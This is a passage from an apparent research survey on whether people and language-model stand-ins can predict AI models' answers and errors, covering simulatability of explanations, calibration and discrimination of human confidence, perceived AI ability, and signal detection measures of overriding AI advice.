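Some annotators thought the explanation was enough to predict the answer, because it compared two average lifespans and a reader could do the same for turtles and sharks. Others thought it wasn't enough, because it gave no lifespan for either animal. Both readings are reasonable, since the explanation's method applies to the new question but its facts don't. The choice affects the precision score, because the question counts for or against the explanation if an annotator predicts "yes" but has no effect if she leaves it out.

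To reduce such disagreements, Yanda Chen and colleagues told annotators to judge what the explanation logically implies about the model's answer. Annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, but could fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, because people know that pigs are omnivores. The explanation "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply an answer to that question.

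This rule makes the score depend partly on *f*. If the model wrongly believes that pigs aren't omnivores, it can answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, yet its precision falls. The researchers accepted this because checking what the model believes about every new question would take too long.

A person's own knowledge can also raise the score. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model's reasoning is that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A person who knows that a dollar bill weighs a gram will predict "yes", and she will be right if the model has learned this too. Her correct prediction then mainly shows that she and the model have learned the same fact.

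The rule doesn't clearly settle the turtle question either, since people may disagree about whether a shark's lifespan is common knowledge. The annotators had passed a qualifying test and could ask the researchers for help, but their agreement on StrategyQA was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a second task, about which of two replies to an online post the model would prefer, kappa was 0.27. For that task, the researchers used GPT-4 to make the predictions instead, although GPT-4 was also one of the two models being predicted.

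### Checking a summary item by item

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to free text in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They treat the person's expectation as the set of all outputs that contain what is described as important in the explanation. Suppose the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a quotation, the outcome and a statistic. If a new article contains all four and the model's summary of it includes only the first three, precision is 3/4.

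With GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 or 0.89 for news summaries, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the summary. For medical suggestions, it was 0.51 or 0.59. Student annotators checked whether each item appeared in the new input and in the output, but they didn't predict anything. The score therefore measures whether the model did what its explanation implied. That a reader would have drawn the same implications is an untested assumption.

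The study again had no comparison without explanations. This matters especially for the summaries, because most people would expect a news summary to include the key event without being told. A vague explanation can have high precision if it lists what any summary would contain, and the formula does not penalize content that a reader would not have expected.

Yanda Chen and colleagues had suggested another approach, in which a person uses the explanation to pick out the model's real output from a set that includes fakes. The person's choice could then be scored as right or wrong even when the model's output is free text, but the difficulty of the test would depend on the fakes.

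### People gained two points and a lot of confidence

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Its 28 volunteers, all students and most of them frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on 50 StrategyQA items. In the first phase, they saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, and in the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

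The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The researchers scored 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, so the gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' comments partly explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, people had to guess. Some also switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

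Explanations appeared to help two language models far more on the same task, raising accuracy by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. In one condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. It guessed on 91.4% of questions, up from 56.6%, while its accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

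The language models were also poor substitutes for the volunteers. Their yes-or-no predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions both answered. On StrategyQA in the 2023 test, GPT-4 had agreed with the annotators almost as closely as the annotators agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50). Those annotators had strict rules about what counted as an implication, which may have made them easier to imitate than people predicting in their own way.

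### How much of the gain is about this model

In the largest of the 2026 studies, language models made the predictions instead of people. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. For example, a model might decide whether one patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models would then predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation.

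Explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = 9.55 / 27.5 ≈ 35%.

Explanations removed about a third of the errors in predicting GPT-5.2. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Without explanations, all five often expected an answer to change when it didn't, especially the weaker ones. Explanations reduced this bias, which accounts for some of the gain.

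To see how much the gain depended on the model explaining itself, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across all five model families, the gain with the replacement explanations was between 88% and 95% of the original gain.

Mayne and colleagues emphasise the difference, which was consistent and suggests that models know something about themselves that other models don't. But most of the benefit didn't require that knowledge. An explanation borrowed from another model may help because it contains information about the task (*f*). It may also describe *g* correctly, since two models that give the same answer may have used the same criteria.

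Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve into the men, which contradicts that principle. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from several smaller models made predictions less accurate on average.

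### Written reasons compared with influential sentences

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares models' self-explanations with verbalised feature attributions. To produce the attributions, a program changes parts of a passage, records how the model's output changes, and ranks the parts by influence. A template then turns the ranking into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by those sentences.

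Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, again with no people involved. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the gain from each explanation in percentage points, counting only predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
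|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most in predicting the model's answers. Attributions that quoted one influential sentence helped less, but still much more than a reason the model wrote after answering. Most of the gain from attributions disappeared when a language model rewrote them in more fluent wording.

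The order may not hold for other tasks. For some of the models that Mayne and colleagues studied, explanations written for the user helped more than the reasoning that preceded the answer, even though that reasoning was about five times as long.

Much of the benefit of reasoning again came from information about the task. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and Llama's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that Llama would give no answer. Anyone who noticed this mismatch could have made the same prediction without knowing anything about Llama.

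Hong and Roth also tried a different stand-in for people, a small model that they trained to imitate the language model's answers, with or without explanations. Reasoning helped here too, but the results for attributions agreed poorly with GPT-5-mini's and were sometimes the opposite. These results suggest that the choice of stand-in can change which explanation looks best. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses a trained stand-in, citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgments of how useful explanations are.

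### Predicting the answer without using the explanation

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* showed that a language model standing in for a person can score well without an explanation. The models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifiers were wrong on half the test items, so a model that always gave the true label would score 50%.

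In one condition, the stand-ins received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still scored above 70% on several datasets. Because the classifier was right on half the items and wrong on the other half, even a stand-in that matched all of its right outputs would need to match at least 40% of its wrong ones to reach 70%. The stand-ins must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without any information about it, and balancing the items doesn't remove that advantage.

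Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions. One method's explanation of the class "dentist" listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another's listed "Scholarship" and "Professor". The two methods had the same average score, 71%, on the set of biographies that included dentists. Telling the stand-in to simulate a classifier generally lowered its score.

Three of the four stand-ins benefited slightly from the explanations, most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The stand-ins were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations clearly changed the predictions.

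A score from a study without people is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how well the stand-in predicts the answers without explanations. If it already predicts them well, a high score with explanations is weak evidence that the explanations helped. A small gain is also ambiguous, because people who lack the stand-in's knowledge might have learned more from the same explanation, or less, as the 28 volunteers did.

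One attempted remedy is to hide the class names, so that the stand-in has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" and can't solve the task itself. To test this, the researchers invented an explanation that gave only the real name of each class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It contained nothing about how the classifier reached its outputs, but it scored higher than every genuine method of the same kind, because the stand-in could classify the biographies itself once it knew which class was which.

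## Judging when a language model will be right

People who use a language model often need to predict only whether its answer will be right, not what the answer will be. Players of the factory game could learn to judge this from a hundred similar objects. But a user of a general-purpose model may have seen it answer three questions about cooking and then have to guess whether it can handle one about tax, which means forming a belief about *z* for a case unlike any she has seen.

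### From one answer to another question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from two standard collections and covered 79 tasks, from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments.

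For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs. BERT predicted that people are more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

A user can generalise sensibly from a model's answers and still be wrong about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second is better, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do all three. If she gives it 100 questions of each kind, it gets 200 of the 300 right, or 67%. The first model gets 100% right if its user gives it only arithmetic. With the factory game's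 payoffs, the better model's user would lose $8 and the worse model's user would earn $4.

To see whether real models mislead people in this way, the researchers compared estimated beliefs with the answers of eight models. If *b* is the believed chance that the model will be right, the belief scores *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. They then divided the total score by the highest possible total. A larger α puts more weight on the model's mistakes. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

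GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a small model, moved from lowest (0.466) to highest (0.392). The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The reversal is small, though. With α = 99, almost all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average doubt about those answers. Judging by the scores, the estimated belief that GPT-4 would be right on such questions averaged 62% or 63%, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The comparison used 500 sampled question pairs, and the table of scores has no margins of error.

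The method also explains part of the reversal. The survey didn't name any models, so no participant judged these ones, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates. The estimates depend on the two questions and on whether the first answer was right, but not on which model gave it. A model that gets more first questions right will therefore tend to raise the estimates for other questions, including those it gets wrong. Making fewer mistakes doesn't in itself improve its score at the 99% threshold, because the score is divided by the highest possible total.

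All eight models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. A smaller experiment may be more relevant today. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had given them, then predicted whether the same source would answer another question correctly. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person than if it came from the AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* offers a possible reason, citing Dreyfuss and Raux: people assume that what is hard for a person is also hard for a language model.

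### Calibration and discrimination

After a language model answers, the user has to decide how much to believe the answer. Her confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is whether her confidence matches how often the model is right. Of the answers she gives a 70% chance of being right, 70% should be right. To measure this, researchers sort her judgments into bins by confidence and compute

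calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |average confidence in bin *m* − share of right answers in bin *m*|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of judgments in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is whether a person is more confident in the model's right answers than in its wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

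Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and Cara and Dan judge them all:

| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the 60 right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence in each of the 40 wrong answers | 60% | 85% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

Cara knows only how often the model is right overall. Dan can tell every right answer from every wrong one, but he is far too confident in the wrong ones. If both accept answers only when they are at least 80% confident, Cara accepts none and Dan accepts all 40 mistakes. Dan could avoid this by raising his threshold to 90%, but no threshold would let Cara separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is therefore the better evidence that someone knows *z* case by case.

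### What people believed about three models' answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well 301 people could judge whether a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

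The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities. The researchers define the calibration gap as the difference between people's calibration and the model's, and the discrimination gap as the same difference for AUC.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
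| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People given ordinary explanations could barely tell any model's right answers from its wrong ones. The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions, where people were mostly overconfident, but small for GPT-4o mini.

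The choice of questions affects the calibration figures. The researchers picked questions spread across the range of each model's confidence, and GPT-4o mini answered 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A participant who knew the 85% figure and gave it as their estimate for every question would have had a calibration error of 0.22 in the experiment and zero on the larger sample. The choice of questions can't explain all of the overconfidence, because PaLM 2's accuracy hardly changed (51% to 50%) and people's calibration error was largest for that model.

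The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, in which the researchers had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. They then kept only the judgments for which the wording matched that confidence. People's calibration and discrimination both improved. The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three levels to give good results on the same data, which inflates the results, but for GPT-3.5 the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations.

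Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the model's confidence.

Better knowledge of *z* also did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after judging the model's. When their answer differed from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who correctly rejected the model's answer still had to choose among three other options, and most didn't know the subject.

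Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only as far as that confidence is accurate. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that recent models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who believed their stated confidence would therefore trust their answers too much on hard tasks and too little on the easiest ones.

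Participants might learn to correct for such errors. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates this skill. People see moving dots for one second. They then see an AI's claim about which colour has more dots, along with its stated confidence, and judge whether the claim is correct. The numbers of dots are actually equal, so looking harder can't help. As in the factory game, participants can succeed only by learning *z*, in this case from how the AI's confidence relates to its errors.

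### Ability and difficulty as people see them

A person's prediction that an AI will get nine of twelve questions right depends on how capable she thinks the AI is and how hard she thinks the questions are for it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) separated the two with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on *a* − *d*, the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Here, *a* and *d* are the AI's ability and the questions' difficulty for the AI as the participant sees them, and the researchers estimate both from her predictions.

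In a common version of the method, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the AI's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the topic. Suppose Eve expects an AI to get 75% of questions about cities right and 50% of questions about mathematics. Then *a* − *d* is 1.1 for cities and 0 for mathematics. Finn expects 90% and 75%, which gives 2.2 and 1.1. Both therefore think mathematics is harder for the AI by 1.1, and Finn rates the AI's ability 1.1 higher than Eve does. Their predictions differ by 15 percentage points for cities and 25 for mathematics, but under this method both gaps come from the same disagreement about the AI's ability.

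The method can also put people on one scale when they judged different sets of questions, provided that the sets have some questions or people in common. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) draws the same distinction between score and ability, but for real rather than perceived performance. It gives a case in which a score falls from 62% to 40% because the mix of questions changed, while ability stays the same.

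Kelly and colleagues recruited 203 people in January 2023. Each answered 16 sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, so the study's difficulty levels apply to whole sets rather than single questions. After every set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores.

People who never saw the real scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. People who did see the scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, people still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

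Participants noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others. But they expected its abilities in the four topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar for AI and people. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias. It could lead someone who has seen a model do well on cities to trust it too much on mathematics.

People who thought they had done badly on a set of questions lowered their expectations of another person, but hardly changed those of an AI. This fits poorly with the idea that people judge a model by what is hard for humans. Both might be true if people use human difficulty to compare questions but don't treat their own score as a guide to an AI's.

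A predicted score covers all twelve questions, so it doesn't show whether a participant knows which ones the AI will get wrong. She could correctly predict a score of eight out of twelve without being able to identify any of the four errors.

### What a bid reveals about beliefs

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an April 2026 experiment, people saw an AI fail on easy or hard diagram tasks before bidding to use it. In the first phase, participants saw ten sketches, each with a prompt for the AI, and earned 10 cents each time they correctly guessed whether it would produce the right diagram. In the second phase, they bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams with their own prompts, and won 50 cents if it succeeded. The price was random, and they paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance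 was worth to them.

People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. This difference was not significant (*p* = 0.161), although the researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

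These bids measure later use, and they measure beliefs about errors only indirectly. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would bid 50 cents times her estimate of the chance of success, so bids of 27 and 21 cents would imply estimates of 54% and 42%. The people who made those bids had seen the AI succeed 90% and 50% of the time, respectively. They may have bid less because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good enough prompt.

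An average bid can also hide what people learned about *z*. Suppose half of the new diagrams are simple and half are complex. A participant who has learned that the AI fails on simple diagrams bids 5 cents for those and 45 for complex ones. Another who has learned the opposite pattern does the reverse. Both average 25 cents, so if average bids don't differ, people may have learned the patterns very well or not at all.

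The guesses in the first phase measured *z*ᴴ directly, but the researchers collected them to keep people engaged and based their hypotheses on the bids. They also asked before and after the experiment how useful people expected AI to be. Easy errors lowered these ratings more than hard ones did (*p* = 0.036), so people's beliefs may have changed without affecting what they would pay.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measures people's beliefs about an AI separately from their use of it. Before a task, participants state how accurate they expect the AI to be, and what accuracy they would expect if its next answer were right or wrong. In each of ten trials they choose whether to hand the question to the AI, and afterwards they state their belief again. They also rate their confidence in themselves, so researchers can tell whether someone delegates because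 she trusts the AI or because she doubts her own ability.

### Answers that are partly wrong

Most of these experiments count an answer as either right or wrong. This works for multiple-choice questions, and fairly well for GPT-4o mini's trivia answers, which had a median length of two words. A yes-or-no *z* is too coarse for a summary that makes ten claims, as it is for prices, because one wrong date would count the same as ten false claims.

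Vafa and colleagues mention that quality could be a number instead of a yes or no, and Steyvers and colleagues leave longer answers as an open question. Researchers could score the share of claims that are right and compare it with the share a person expected. They would have to word the question carefully. If a model always gets seven of ten claims in a summary right, the correct answer to "How much of this summary is right?" is 70%, but the correct answer to "How likely is this summary to be entirely right?" is zero.

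A share also doesn't show where the errors are. Two readers may both expect three wrong claims, but only a reader who can identify them can correct the summary. If researchers ask for a probability for each claim, they can calculate calibration and discrimination across claims as they do across answers. They would still have to decide how to count important omissions and how much each error matters, since a wrong dose in a medical summary is worse than a misspelled name.

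### When the model changes

A measured belief about a model's accuracy can become wrong when the model changes. Suppose a user thinks a model is right 70% of the time. If it is right 55% of the time, she is overconfident by 15 points. If the developers then replace it with a model that is right 90% of the time, she is underconfident by 20 points, though her belief hasn't changed. Kelly and colleagues matched the AIs in their study to human accuracy, so the expectation that an AI would do much better than a person was too high. The same expectation may be about right for a current model.

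People's beliefs also change as they gain experience with language models, so Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such data repeatedly. Their survey didn't name a model, so other researchers could compare the same beliefs with a new model's answers. But a poor match might mean either that the new model fails where people don't expect it to or that people's beliefs have changed since the survey. To tell which, researchers would have to ask new participants the same questions and compare both sets of beliefs with the same model.

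## Why scores from different measures cannot be compared directly

The same score can be well above the baseline on one measure and well below it on another. In Hase and Bansal's forward tests, students correctly predicted 69.7% of a classifier's outputs before they saw any explanations, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Lai and Tan's participants also scored 69.7% when they judged hotel reviews with the model's prediction and two examples on the screen, but they would have scored about 87% by accepting every prediction.

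The two groups also answered different questions. The table lists the main measures from the experiments so far and shows whether each one concerns the true answer (*f*), the model's answer (*g*) or the model's error (*z*). The last column gives other things that can raise the score.

| Measure | Experiment | Prediction | Concept reached | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of a guess to the model's price | Apartments | Hidden | *g* | Knowing real prices |
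| Forward simulation | Film reviews and incomes | Hidden | *g* | Sharing the model's mistaken beliefs; practice |
| Predicting the AI's answer with the truth on screen | Fat in meals | Hidden | *g*, and so *z* | Assuming that the AI is usually right |
| Earnings | Factory game | Shown | *z* | A level of caution that suits the payoffs |
| Final accuracy | Hotel reviews | Shown | *f* and *z* together | Copying a model that is better than the person |
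| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Two-step advice studies | Hidden, then shown | *z*, or knowing which of one's own answers are sound | Switching often (AI reliance) or rarely (self-reliance) |
| Agreement | Invented income profiles | Shown | Belief about *z*, right or wrong | Predictions that look plausible |
| Simulation precision | Language models' yes-or-no answers | Hidden | Whether *g* fits the explanation | Facts that the reader and the model both know |
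| AUC of confidence ratings | Language models' answers | Shown | *z* | Knowing the subject |
| Perceived predictability | Questionnaire | Neither | Confidence in one's own idea of *g* | Having just read a list of reasons |

Even two studies that use the same measure can produce scores that don't compare, for reasons unrelated to what people understood.

### The number of possible answers

Zoe, the imagined participant who knows only which answers the model gets wrong, scored 100% on loan files because reversing a wrong answer gave her the right one. Suppose each case has four possible answers and the model is still right on 80 of 100. Zoe keeps those 80 answers. She knows the other 20 are wrong but has to guess among the three remaining answers for each, so she corrects about a third of them and scores about 86.7%.

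With *k* possible answers and a model that is right on a share *p* of cases, her expected accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1).

For this model, Zoe would score 90% with three answers and 85% with five, though her knowledge of *z* is perfect in both cases. Researchers sometimes rescale scores so that random guessing counts as zero, but Zoe's rescaled score would still fall from 100% with two answers to 82% with four.

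Adding answer options also makes a test more informative. With four options, Fay, who knows only the true answers, still scores 100%, but Zoe now scores lower. Researchers can measure both abilities by asking participants whether the model is right before asking them for the answer, and scoring the two responses separately.

### How readily people override the model

Hana and Ivo each see a model's answers to 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, and the model is right on 80. Hana overrides 15 of the 20 errors, but also 40 of the 80 right answers. Ivo overrides 5 errors and 8 right answers. Hana catches three times as many errors as Ivo, but finishes with 55 correct answers to Ivo's 77.

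Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they report one of them. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example in experiments where people listened for a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how it helped explain why radiologists in the 1940s disagreed about the same X-rays. Some needed more evidence than others before they reported a problem.

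The theory assumes that each case gives a person some amount of evidence, and that she reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold, called her criterion. Here the signal is an error by the model. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong answers she overrides, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right answers she overrides. Then

*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*) and *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

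where Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is zero for someone who can't tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, *c*, is negative for someone who overrides readily and positive for someone who rarely does.

For Hana, *d*′ = Z(0.75) − Z(0.50) = 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. For Ivo, *d*′ = Z(0.25) − Z(0.10) = −0.67 + 1.28 = 0.61.

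| | Hana | Ivo | Someone who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.67 | 0.61 | – |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.34 | 0.98 | – |
| Final accuracy | 55% | 77% | 80% |
| Agreement with the model | 45% | 87% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Hana and Ivo are about equally good at telling when the model is wrong, but Hana would score far better than Ivo in a study that measured overreliance and far worse in one that measured accuracy.

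Both would have done better by accepting every answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for the best criterion, which depends on how common signals are, how sensitive the person is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad, someone with Hana's sensitivity should override only about 4% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, and would still get only 80.2% of cases right.

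Real results show a similar pattern. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets, including the hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where people predicted whether university students would drop out, the figures were 48% and 34%. The second set of people followed the AI much more. But *d*′ works out at about 0.43 for the ten datasets and 0.36 for the dropout study, so both groups were similarly poor at telling right advice from wrong. (These are rough values, because they treat each group as if it were one person.)

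Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study the people who oversee AI. They extend it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires researchers to choose a standard of fairness. Two studies with different standards would count different outputs as signals, so their sensitivities would not be comparable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and lists reasons why an overseer might miss a problem, such as evidence that is unavailable or obscured by a badly designed interface. Low sensitivity therefore does not always mean that someone understands the model poorly.

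Readers also need to know what the researchers counted as a hit. Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as a hit, whereas in Hana's case a hit is overriding a wrong answer. Switching between these definitions reverses the sign of *c* but leaves *d*′ unchanged. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applies the same formulas to a different task. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and a hit was recognising a theme that was there. Its *d*′ therefore measures knowledge of *f*, not *z*.

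Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between people who worked alone and people with various kinds of AI help. But all three groups that received recommendations had lower criteria than the unaided group, by 0.19 to 0.34, meaning they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The researchers call this a hidden bias. It may not have been harmful, because the baseline criterion in their analysis was 1.16, which is a strong tendency to answer "no theme", and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is better depends on how many sets contained the theme and which mistakes matter more.

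Sensitivity is also an imperfect remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that *d*′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for signals and non-signals. Researchers can't check this from yes-or-no responses, but they can from confidence ratings. Those ratings also let them calculate AUC, which doesn't depend on a single criterion.

### How often the model is wrong

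Hana would score higher than Ivo if the model were wrong on more than about 44% of cases and both kept overriding it at the same rates as before. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, a balance like the one in the film-review tests, Hana would score 62.5% and Ivo 57.5%.

The same issue affects comparisons between ways of using an AI. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In disagreements, the second person was more likely than people who received advice to choose the AI's answer when it was right (71% compared with 34%), but less likely to reject it when it was wrong (47% compared with 80%).

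The independent procedure was still more accurate, by 4.45 percentage points across the datasets, because the AI was right in most disagreements. If the AI had been wrong in more than about 53% of disagreements and people had behaved the same way, ordinary advice would have been more accurate. A study that measured only how well people caught the AI's errors would also have favoured ordinary advice.

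As with the film-review tests, separate scores for the model's right and wrong answers would let readers calculate the overall score for any mix of the two. This works only if people override the model at the same rates however often it errs, and they may not if they notice that errors have become rarer or more common.

### Learning and payment

The player whose choices Bansal and colleagues traced would have seemed not to understand Marvin's errors if the factory game had stopped after 20 rounds, but she later learned the rule. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants completed ten trials with feedback and ten without. Sensitivity was higher in the second half in every group, and the criterion fell in two of the groups that received recommendations. An average over all 20 trials would combine answers from before and after these changes. Researchers should therefore report results by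 stage and say when participants received feedback.

How people are paid affects what they should do with the same belief. Someone who thinks the model is 70% likely to be right should accept its answer if all mistakes cost the same. In the factory game she should reject it, because accepting is worthwhile only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Only seven consistently used the same rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers, and 14 paid a flat fee.

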